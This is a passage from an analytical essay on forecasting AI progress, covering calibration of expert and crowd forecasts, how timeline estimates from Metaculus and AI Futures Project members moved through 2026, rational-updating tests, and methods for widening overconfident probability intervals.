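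The experts' 10% for 2027 therefore probably understates how likely they thought AI was to find a proof by then. Their 20% for 2030 is a better guide, although some panellists thought the rules made even that date nearly impossible. An event with a 20% chance is not very surprising. The speed was more surprising, since AI solved two of the problems within fifteen months of the survey. But the two successes are not independent, because both followed from the same rapid improvement in AI mathematics.

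### The Riemann hypothesis and out-of-date estimates

*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that days before Alpöge's announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus for the date of a Riemann proof was 2035. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the Metaculus estimate from July as the 2040s. Mowshowitz warns that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the site's figure lags behind their current beliefs. He thinks their real estimate was somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026.

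Comparing an event with the last estimate before it is misleading in another way. Suppose that the chance of a proof was truly about 7.4% in every year, which puts the median nine years ahead. As long as no proof appears, the median stays nine years ahead, so even a perfect forecaster would seem to be nine years out on the day before the proof. A fairer test is how much probability forecasters gave to a proof within, say, the following year. A central estimate of 2035 doesn't reveal this, but under the same assumption it would be about 7%, making the proof a one-in-fourteen event. (The constant yearly chance is an illustration.)

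Under the same assumption, treating Tao's date as a median 24 years away gives a lower probability for the next year, less than 3%. But Tao suggested the date in conversation, and may not have meant it as a median or had a particular distribution in mind.

The proof also led to a large revision in the other direction. Within about a week, the price of a real-money bet that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP, another Millennium Prize Problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

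### Predictions that came too soon and doubts that held

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In April 2019, Elon Musk told Tesla investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Both expected progress much too soon, the opposite error from that of the tournament's superforecasters. Neither gave a full set of probabilities, so their failures show that experts and company leaders can expect too much, but not how often they do.

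People who gave early arrival little or no chance have usually been right so far. Hardly any of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within ten years, and machines had not reached it by then. None of the Fellows who answered Oren Etzioni's poll in March 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived by March 2026.

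Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave human-level machines a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave them a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. Such machines had not arrived by either date, but this is very little evidence that 0% would have been a better forecast. Someone who said 10% gave a 90% chance to what happened, so each outcome shifts the odds towards a forecast of 0% by a factor of only 1.1.

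The tournament's record has a similar weakness. Many of its resolved questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, which partly explains why always predicting no change did so well. A forecaster can make many near-zero forecasts, see none of the events happen, and still have given them too little probability. If 30 independent events each have a true probability of 2%, a forecaster who gives each one 0.1% still has a 55% chance of seeing none of them happen.

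### Calibration over many questions

Before the results of 2025 and 2026 were known, Metaculus reviewed its record on AI, which then included 64 resolved yes-or-no questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The site's combined forecast scored 0.207. In a simulation that assumed this forecast was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the record is compatible with good calibration but can't establish it.

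Metaculus did better on 88 questions with numerical answers, with an error score of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers. But its combined forecast was overconfident on the questions where it did worst, according to a reply under the review. A good average can hide this because the score Metaculus used limits the penalty for any single miss. A logarithmic score, which depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to the actual answer, has no such limit and penalizes overconfidence much more.

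The largest study of calibration covers about a million resolved questions on the betting sites Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and on Metaculus. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, found that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, even when forecasts were made early and information was scarce. The PNAS version, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, adds that forecasts in some highly consequential areas were consistently too high or too low. Blizovsky (2026), in a Hebrew article on the study, reports that the platforms overestimated the probability of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated it in elections.

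Someone who knew only that technology forecasts tend to be too high would have lowered their AI forecasts in 2022 and made them worse. That tendency fits the tournament's green technology questions much better. An average over many kinds of technology questions can't show whether forecasts of AI capabilities err in the same direction. The study's questions also ran for anywhere from hours to years, so good calibration overall doesn't show that people can forecast AI decades ahead.

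### Which results people hear about

Collections of famous forecasting failures reveal little about calibration. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters give each of a thousand events a 5% chance. About fifty will happen, and journalists will write about many of those because nobody expected them, but about few of the other 950. Readers will then see dozens of apparent failures, although the forecasters made no mistake. *Long range subjective probability* likewise distinguishes the many anecdotes of spectacular forecasting flops from systematic evidence of accuracy.

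Many old predictions are also too vague to score. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether it came true depends on what counts as reliable. The predictions people remember are often the clearly wrong ones rather than the vague ones.

Questions about dates create a subtler bias. The question of when AI would win an olympiad gold could resolve as soon as AI won one, but if AI had made no progress, the question would still be open and nobody could yet count a forecast of 2027 as too early. After a few years, the date questions that have resolved are therefore mostly those where the event came early, even if the forecasters were right on average. A reviewer can avoid this bias by choosing a cut-off date and including every question asked. If well-calibrated forecasters gave each of a hundred milestones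 a 5% chance of happening by that date, about five should have happened.

In September 2026, OpenAI tried all six open Millennium Prize Problems and announced a solution to one, the Riemann hypothesis. Counting only the success would overstate what the system could do. But the proof's importance was not decided only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that over three decades people had named it in advance as the mathematical result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. According to Häggström, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis.

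### How far milestones stand in for transformative AI

In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. The 2025 survey had a similar result for arrival dates. People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 forecast the results of the tests of AI ability slightly better than people who expected it sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Neither group's record on these tests therefore shows that its arrival dates are better.

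People may also agree about future test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who expected AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. RE-Bench, for example, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves many simultaneous tasks and millions of lines of code. An AI system could beat the human experts' score on RE-Bench and still be unable to run a research project.

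The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results largely support him, with revenue as a possible exception. Even forecasters who expected AI to outperform people at everything within a few years underestimated AI revenue by almost half.

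Mathematics may be an especially poor guide to AI's usefulness elsewhere, because a computer can check a proof. An AI system can therefore make many attempts and keep the one that works. A company trying to manage a factory or treat patients with AI has no such checker. Even in mathematics, a correct proof may not bring the understanding mathematicians want. In Brumfiel's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they have learned little from the Navier–Stokes solution.

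The opposing argument is that AI research also has results that a computer can test, such as whether a new training method lowers a model's error. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. Häggström, a mathematician, thinks that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. If they are right, AI's results in mathematics are direct evidence about one route to transformative AI, in which AI speeds up research before it can do most jobs. Those results would still be weak evidence of how soon businesses will use AI for work that is hard to check.

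One commentator suggested that the Riemann hypothesis may have been easier than people thought. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, conceded the point but replied that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier than expected. After a surprise like this, a forecaster can revise their view of the problem, which affects few other forecasts, or their view of AI, which affects nearly all of them. A single surprise fits either explanation, but several surprises on different problems are harder to explain by assuming that each problem was easier than it looked.

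How much a milestone should change an arrival forecast depends on how closely the forecaster thinks the two are linked. By Bayes' rule, the probability of AGI after an olympiad gold is

P(AGI | gold) = P(AGI) × P(gold | AGI) / P(gold)

Suppose one person in 2022 held both of the superforecasters' estimates, 1% for AGI by 2030 and 2.3% for an olympiad gold by 2025. If they thought the gold had a 50% chance of happening by 2025 in a world on course for AGI by 2030, the gold should raise their probability of AGI from 1% to about 22%. If they thought the chance was 10%, their probability of AGI should rise to about 4%. If they thought the gold was no more likely in such a world than in any other, their probability of AGI should stay at 1%. These illustrative calculations leave out everything else that happened between 2022 and 2025. The tournament's figures don't show which of these views the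 superforecasters held, because participants gave a separate probability for each event.

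## Telling intervals that are too narrow from forecasts that are too late

A forecaster who gave transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, and now thinks that was too low, can either move the whole forecast earlier or keep its centre where it is and spread the probability more widely. The right correction depends on whether the original forecast was too late or too narrow, and the wrong one can make the forecast worse.

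### Moving a forecast and widening it

As an illustration, suppose two people in 2022 each drew their forecast as a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The first centred it on 2045 with a standard deviation of 6.4 years, and the second on 2075 with a standard deviation of 19.3 years. About two-thirds of a normal curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre.

| | Median 2045, standard deviation 6.4 years | Median 2075, standard deviation 19.3 years |
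|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 1% | 1% |
| Chance by 2040 | 22% | 3% |
| Chance by 2060 | 99% | 22% |
| Chance by 2030 after moving the curve 15 years earlier | 50% | 6% |
| Chance by 2030 after doubling the standard deviation | 12% | 12% |

If the first person's only mistake was being too sure of 2045, doubling the standard deviation gives a sensible 12%, while moving the curve 15 years earlier turns a remote possibility into an even chance. If the second person's forecast was simply too late, the curve should be moved earlier. Doubling its standard deviation instead would wrongly raise the chance of arrival after 2120 from 1% to 12%, because a forecast that is too late already gives those dates too much probability.

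The second person's 12% is also partly an artefact of the bell curve, which is so wide that it puts about 8% of its probability before 2022, the year the forecast was made. Removing those impossible dates cuts the chance of arrival by 2030 to about 4%, while the same correction to the first person's curve leaves 9%. Widening a distant forecast therefore raises the chance of early arrival by less than the table suggests.

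The two forecasters agree about 2030 but disagree sharply about 2040 and 2060, so asking about later dates tells them apart. The 2022 forecasting tournament asked participants about AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Smooth curves through their answers, drawn on the logarithm of the waiting time, give a median AGI date of about 2071 for the superforecasters and about 2052 for the AI experts.

Moving the superforecasters' curve earlier until its median matches the AI experts' raises their chance for 2030 from 1% to about 4%. Keeping their median but giving them the AI experts' spread, in proportion to the wait, raises it to about 3%. Making both changes raises it to the AI experts' 9%. The superforecasters therefore had a later median than the AI experts and also gave less weight to dates long before their median. They were still unsure of the date, since they left a quarter of their probability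 for arrival after 2100 or never. This calculation is only a rough guide, because a group's medians need not match any one member's forecast and there were only five AI experts, who could have been wrong themselves.

### What revisions reveal

Comparing two groups can't show which had the right spread. Another check is how much people change their minds. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) starts from the principle that when people update rationally, their beliefs move, on average, as much as their uncertainty falls. Someone who keeps changing their forecast without becoming more certain is probably making a mistake, even if nobody knows the right forecast.

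Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero, a change of 0.25. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50%, and the second toss moves it to zero or 100%, a further change of 0.5. The squared changes add up to 1/16 if the first coin lands tails and 5/16 if it lands heads, for an average of 3/16. That equals the initial uncertainty, which they measure as p(1 − p), or 0.25 × 0.75.

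The same rule holds for the expected value of a quantity such as an arrival date. If v is the forecaster's mean date at each revision, then

E[sum of (v₍ₜ₊₁₎ − vₜ)²] = E[variance at the start − variance at the end]

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The rule holds because a rational forecaster's uncertainty today consists of the uncertainty they expect to have left after the next piece of news and the amount that news may move their mean.

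Suppose a forecaster states a standard deviation of 5 years (a variance of 25) and then revises the mean date by 6, 5 and 4 years. The squares of these revisions are 36, 25 and 16, which add up to 77. Even if the forecaster ended up certain, the variance could have fallen by only 25, so the forecast moved about three times as much as expected. But the rule holds only on average, and a rational forecaster could see movement of 77 or more up to about a third of the time (25/77). One such record is a reason for suspicion, and several independent ones would be strong evidence.

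Squaring removes the direction of the revisions, so revisions of 6, 5 and 4 years count the same whether all three moved the forecast earlier, for a total of 15 years, or the second moved it later, for a net change of 5 years earlier. Both records suggest that the stated range was too narrow, but only the first gives much reason to think it was also too late.

Overreaction to news can also cause too much movement. In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to the geopolitical tournament whose volunteers were well calibrated. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than they should have, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Careless reporting also inflates movement. If each date a forecaster states contains a random error with a standard deviation of 2 years, the errors add an average of about 8 to each squared revision, which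 would account for 24 of the 77 in the example.

The test also needs the forecaster's stated variance. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without it, any sequence of expected values could be rational, however erratic. For example, a rational person's expected value could swing between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times if there were a tiny chance that the answer was ten billion or minus ten billion.

This is a serious problem for arrival dates, which have long late tails. A 5% chance that transformative AI takes a thousand years is enough to give a forecast a standard deviation of more than 200 years, and no plausible set of revisions would look excessive compared with that. If the forecaster thinks transformative AI may never arrive, the mean date doesn't exist. Most forecasters publish medians rather than means, and the rule doesn't apply to medians.

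A related rule does work for medians. If someone gives an event a probability of p, the chance that they will later give it q or more can't exceed p/q, since otherwise their later probabilities would average more than p. A forecaster who says 1% today should see at most a 5% chance of later saying 20% or more. When a forecaster's median moves from 2060 to 2040, their probability of arrival by 2040 has risen to 50%, so the chance of moving that far or further was at most twice the probability they first gave to arrival by 2040. A forecast that breaks this limit had too thin an early tail, which could be because its interval was too narrow or because the whole forecast was too late.

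### How the forecasts moved

AI researchers gave human-level machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The earlier forecast was wide enough to allow for this large one-year change. A lognormal curve through the 2022 survey's 10% and 50% dates gives a 38% chance of arrival by 2047, and a rational forecaster could raise that 38% to 50% up to 76% of the time. The result is nearly the same for the question about automating every occupation.

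That means the combined forecast was not too narrow, but individual researchers' forecasts could still have been. Different researchers answered each year, and the combined curve is wide partly because they disagree with one another, so each of them could have been too sure of a different date.

Metaculus's forecast moved much further. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reports that by July 2023, the site's date for a general AI system had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. If the earlier forecast had an 80% interval from a third of the median wait to three times that wait, it implied about a 6% chance of arrival by October 2031, and at most a 12% chance that the median would later move that early. An interval from a quarter to four times the median wait would raise that limit to 22%. The old forecast therefore probably had too thin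 an early tail, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The people forecasting also changed over the year, and the question requires abilities that transformative AI might not need, such as assembling a car from written instructions.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates for AGI that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have held. Both are members of the AI Futures Project, which published the list and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Three months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. The Metaculus dates for 2025 and January 2026 come from 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation that follows AI forecasts, and the latest date comes from Metaculus itself.

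| Forecaster | 2020–21 | 2022–23 | Early 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | About 2070 | Mid-2057, then October 2031 | July 2031 | November 2033 | November 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | 2050, then 2030 | 2029, then 2027 | 2027, then 2028 | December 2030 | Mid-2029 |
| Lifland | 2060 | 2050 | 2031 | January 2035 | Mid-2033 |

Some of these entries are less exact than they look. Kokotajlo's 2050 is reconstructed from a 40% chance he gave for 2040, and his 2030 referred to a "point of no return", not to AGI. Several newspapers that reported a delay in the group's forecast made a similar mistake by comparing 2027, the year the authors had thought most likely, with a later median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

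In November 2026 the group's forecasts moved sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development much. The forecasts published in January did not include this condition, so it may explain part of the change.

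Forethought reports that Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 had a median of 2030 but an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. That forecast gave arrival before 2028 a probability of between 10% and 27%. Even if he gave it only 10% then and gives it 65% now, a rational forecaster could make an increase that large up to 15% of the time.

Lifland's 2021 forecast did worse. He gave transformative AI a little over 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, and a lognormal curve through those points gives only about a 1% chance of arrival before 2028. If he now gives at least 35%, his 2021 forecast implied at most about a 3% chance of such a rise, or slightly more if "over 10%" meant 12%. He also put a third of his probability after 2100, so his forecast was hardly too narrow at the late end. By his own account, he had discounted forecasts of early arrival because he thought people drawn to AI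 safety tended to favour them, and in 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two AI tests. Both explanations suggest that his forecast was too late. But he is one person, and forecasters who change their minds dramatically attract more attention.

### Asking the same people twice

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids the problem of changing respondents. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked panellists how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

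Some individuals changed their answers by more than those averages suggest, in both directions. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. These changes alone make the average squared revision at least 0.26. The experts' average answers in 2026 imply a variance somewhat above 1, part of which is disagreement between panellists. If a typical panellist's own variance was about 1 in 2025, rational updating would require it to have fallen by at least a quarter, which is a lot to learn about 2040 in nine months.

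This question suits Augenblick and Rabin's test better than any arrival date does because its scale has a top and a bottom. Applying the test properly would require each panellist's variance in both rounds. Inconsistent answers could also explain the movement. Few people remember exactly what they answered nine months ago, and a random error of about a third of a level in each answer would be enough to produce 0.26. The question also concerns AI's importance in a fixed year, so a panellist could raise their answer because they expect AI sooner or expect it to matter more.

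### Repeated moves in one direction

Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. It then moved later twice, and then earlier again. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found a similar pattern among about fifteen forecasters. Most moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, only one moved earlier, while several moved later. Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

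Forecasters who update by the rules of probability should expect their revisions to average zero, but the likely direction of the next revision can be quite predictable. FutureSearch's remark that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which way they will update is therefore too strong. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that AI research meets an obstacle that would delay AGI by decades. Each year without one, a rational forecaster should move slightly earlier, because one more chance of delay has passed. Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough should move slightly later each year that it fails to come. A run of small steps in one direction is therefore weak evidence of error, but a run of large ones, like Lifland's steps of ten and twelve years, is harder to explain this way.

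Two kinds of error could produce such a run. A forecaster might start too late but weigh each new result correctly, and so move earlier as results come in. Or they might give each result too little weight and catch up gradually. The second kind of forecaster moves even when nothing new has happened, so an outsider who knows only the old evidence can predict the next revision. Lifland may be an example. He attributes his 2024 move from 2038 to 2035 at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, though those people may have told him things he didn't know.

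The same person can both update too slowly and overreact. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they would respond too little to a major advance and take years to catch up, while revising their forecasts back and forth in response to minor news.

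The swings in forecasts during 2025 and 2026 look partly like overreaction. 80,000 Hours attributes the move to later dates to several discoveries, including that models trained to reason about mathematics and code had not become equally good at errands such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of those models' improvement had also come from giving them more time to think, which was too expensive to keep increasing at the same rate. A few weeks after that analysis, forecasters moved their dates earlier again in response to new coding models. The organisation judged that opinion had probably overshot in both directions. It had good reason to think so, but the new models were also real evidence that would have led a rational forecaster to choose earlier dates.

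A forecast can also become wider or narrower while its median barely changes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. He saw a reasonable case that the same evidence made full automation by 2033 more likely, because steady progress made the existing trend more trustworthy, but he thought other evidence outweighed it. If he had accepted that case, he would have assigned less probability to dates before 2028 and to dates after 2033, and his median might hardly have moved.

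### Forecasters who expected early arrival

People who expect AI soon can also be too sure of the date, but their error is more likely to be in the late tail. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in February 2025 that AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, he put 5% on dates after 2030, while Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of short timelines, put about half there.

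Nobody can yet say that Amodei was wrong, and the events of 2026 have made his dates more plausible. But a forecaster can be right about the date and still have claimed more certainty than the evidence supported. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all, but says that this one is unlikely to come true and would be better if it were more precise. A loosely worded forecast is hard to score even after its date has passed.

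Forethought argues that most people should hold broad distributions, because well-informed experts disagree and a narrow forecast implies that most of them are mistaken. Its author's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Many people who expect transformative AI soon, including Kokotajlo, already have broad distributions, so an early median is not a sign of a narrow range.

Over shorter periods, the AI Futures Project's record is worse. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own contribution had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. When they ran their forecasting model less than three months earlier, even the version with the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November. People who already expected transformative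 AI very soon had given too low a probability to faster progress.

That is a single result, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the model's forecast would have been much less wrong. The 4% also came from the model, not from its authors' overall judgment. But a second error went in the same direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time on METR's tests with the length it can complete when results are easy to check. The author had expected a fourfold difference and found about a twentyfold one.

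The same forecasters had recently erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. By November, METR's estimates implied that AI was speeding up research as much as it did five months later in the scenario. These two comparisons use different measures, and the scenario was never the forecasters' median. But erring in both directions within two years looks more like excessive certainty about the pace of progress than a consistent lean towards early dates.

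### What to expect in the next few years

Forecasts of smaller achievements can show whether a forecaster's intervals are too narrow or too late, provided the forecaster states ranges. Whether transformative AI arrives by 2030 won't show this, because forecasters making either error may have given it the same 1% chance. At the miss rates in the earlier example of a hundred technologies, a forecaster whose ranges were too narrow would see about four of twenty independent achievements arrive before the stated range and about four after it, while one whose ranges were too late would see about eight arrive before and probably none after.

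Questions about when an event will happen resolve first if it happens early, so it is better to ask for a score or quantity at the end of a particular year, when results above and below the forecasts appear together. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability would be by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left. If results on similar questions keep landing above forecasters' medians, their forecasts are too slow, and widening them equally in both directions would be the wrong fix.

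The two errors should also lead to different revisions. Forecasters who were only too late should move their dates earlier until they have caught up, and after that their revisions should average out. If they update too slowly, they will keep moving earlier even in months with little news. Forecasters whose ranges are too narrow will make revisions that are large for their stated uncertainty, some earlier and some later, and those who overreact will often reverse themselves. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its uncertainty should shrink on average as evidence comes in, but could grow if arrival began to look later, because the probability would then spread over more years. A wider range after disappointing progress therefore doesn't prove that the earlier one was too narrow.

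For those who expect AI soon, the end of 2030 matters more. If no system like the one Amodei described exists by then, the outcome will be one to which he gave almost no probability. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 gave that outcome about an even chance, so it would be only weak evidence against his forecast.

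## Methods for widening intervals and eliciting small probabilities

Psychologists and risk analysts have tried to reduce overprecision by changing the question, training the forecaster or adjusting the answer afterwards. Most of their methods widen a forecast without moving its centre, so they help a forecaster who was too sure of a reasonable date more than one whose whole forecast was too late. Researchers have tested them mainly on 80% and 90% intervals, and a method that works for those may not work for probabilities of 1% or less.

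### Dividing probability among bins

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked people to divide 100% among bins that together covered every possible answer. They offered nine bins for the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month later, from below 40°F to 110°F or above. To build a 90% interval from each person's answers, they started with the bin the person thought most likely and added neighbouring bins until the total reached 90%. In all three experiments, these intervals contained the true answer more often than 90% intervals that people stated directly.

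| Question | Participants | Hit rate, stated directly | Hit rate, built from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The midpoints of the bin intervals were no closer to the truth, so the method didn't improve people's central estimates. In the experiment on presidents, it only made the intervals twice as wide, 36 years instead of 18. Bins don't guarantee good calibration either. The economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, who answer in this format, were still much too confident.

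Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that people put some probability in every bin because the form seems to expect it, even when they think a bin is impossible, so they ran ten experiments that measured confidence separately. In one, American football fans guessed how many points a team would score, and some of them then filled in bins. Everyone then estimated the chance that their guess was within five points of the result. The average estimate was about 60%, but only 38% of the guesses were that close. Fans who had filled in bins gave estimates about four percentage points higher than those who had not.

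Across the ten experiments, bins usually raised people's confidence in their best guess and sometimes had no effect on it. Yet in most of Hu and Simmons's comparisons, the intervals built from bins were again wider. Haran and colleagues had reported that people gave wider ordinary intervals after practising with bins, which would suggest a real change in thinking. Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this result with a cleaner design.

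The reason the intervals improved matters for the early tail, though a planner may care only that they contain the truth more often. If people put probability in a bin just because it is offered, the probability they give to early arrival depends on how many early bins the organiser provides.

Take the invented forecast that is too narrow, with a 0.4% chance of arrival within five years. Suppose the forecaster sees eight bins, with boundaries at 5, 10, 15, 21, 30, 63 and 100 years. They distribute 80% of the probability according to their beliefs and, feeling obliged to use every bin, spread the other 20% evenly. The first bin then gets 2.8%. If the organiser splits the first five years into five one-year bins, the same behaviour gives those years 8.7%. (These figures are illustrative.)

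### Letting people choose their own confidence level

Another method asks people to give a range and then say how confident they are in it. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, asked epidemiologists, public health experts and ecologists for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit, a best guess and, finally, their confidence that the range contained the true value. Over three studies with 21, 24 and 34 experts, 80% intervals had a hit rate of 68%, which is better than most of the results described earlier but still overconfident. Two of the studies suggested that these four questions worked better than three questions with a preset confidence level, though the estimated benefit ranged from almost nothing to very large.

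Because each person chooses a different confidence level, an analyst has to convert the ranges before comparing them. If B is the best guess, L the lower limit and C the stated confidence, a common rule sets the new lower limit for a target confidence S at

B − (B − L) × S/C

and treats the upper limit in the same way. Suppose a forecaster's best guess for the arrival of transformative AI is 21 years, with a range of 10 to 40 years and 60% confidence. The rule converts this to an 80% interval of about 6 to 46 years. It cannot be trusted further out. If the forecaster were only 50% confident and the analyst wanted a 98% interval, the lower limit would fall half a year before the date of the forecast.

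Users of the four-step question often ask for the limits before the best guess, hoping to prevent anchoring. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* tested this order in three experiments with 550 members of the public. The order did not affect the width of the intervals or how often they contained the truth. After conversion to 80% confidence, the intervals contained the truth 62% to 67% of the time.

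Best guesses were more accurate when they came last in all nine comparisons, but only one difference was statistically significant. The average gain was less than two percentage points, compared with a typical error of about twenty. The experiments varied only the order of the questions, so they don't show whether choosing one's own confidence level helps.

### Practice with feedback

Training reduced overprecision among Alpert and Raiffa's students and among volunteers in the geopolitical tournament. But a skill learned in one format may not carry over to another. Haran and colleagues describe a procedure in which a person sees an interval and states the probability that it contains the answer. The interval then grows or shrinks until the stated probability matches the target. The procedure reduced overprecision, but people went back to narrow intervals when they had to produce their own.

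Forecasters need a great deal of practice to learn about rare events, because they can give such events far too little probability and still see none of them happen. Karger and colleagues therefore want forecasters to practise in simulated worlds, which can produce thousands of outcomes quickly. They acknowledge that a century of research has shown that training in one subject is hard to transfer to another.

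Karger and colleagues also propose a way to get quick feedback on forecasts of distant events. They would divide accurate forecasters into two teams and reward each for predicting the other's median forecast, so forecasters would learn within days how well they had done, even on a question about 2050. But a team can succeed by predicting a mistake that both teams share. In 2022, a team of superforecasters would have done well by predicting that another team would put the probability of AGI by 2030 at about 1%, whether or not that was reasonable.

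### Adjusting forecasts afterwards

Recalibration leaves forecasters alone and corrects their numbers. A widely used formula turns a stated probability p into

p* = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The formula raises the odds to the power γ. A γ below 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and a γ above 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%. A probability of 50% doesn't change, so applying the formula with a γ below 1 to an arrival forecast's cumulative probabilities widens the forecast but keeps its median.

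The table shows the results of applying this formula, with γ = 0.6, and the eight-bin method to both faulty forecasts. All figures are illustrative.

| Forecast | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Median (years) | Chance of taking over 63 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted | 5% | 19% | 21 | 10% |
| Too narrow | 0.4% | 9% | 21 | 2% |
| Too narrow, after bins | 2.8% | 12% | 21 | 7% |
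| Too narrow, after recalibration | 3.5% | 19% | 21 | 9% |
| Too late | 0.4% | 3% | 48 | 38% |
| Too late, after bins | 2.8% | 8% | 44 | 35% |
| Too late, after recalibration | 3.6% | 12% | 48 | 42% |

Recalibration nearly corrects the narrow forecast, but not the late one. It raises the late forecast's probability of arrival within five years to about the same level, which could make the problem look solved. However, the late forecast still has a median of 48 years, and it now gives even more probability to very late arrival.

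Correcting the location requires a second parameter, which multiplies all the odds by a constant. Multiplying the late forecast's odds by five, without changing γ, brings its median back to 21 years and lowers the chance that arrival takes more than 63 years to 11%. The chance of arrival within five years rises to 2%, which is still too low, although the rest of the forecast is now about right.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) extended the one-parameter formula to forecasts with any number of bins. The extended formula leaves a probability unchanged if it equals one divided by the number of bins. Han and Budescu applied it to cumulative probabilities, where it works differently from the two-outcome formula. With eight bins, the unchanged probability is 12.5%, and a γ of 0.6 would lower the narrow forecast's chance of arrival within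 21 years from 50% to 31%. The median would move to about 32 years, so a correction meant for the forecast's width would make the forecast too late.

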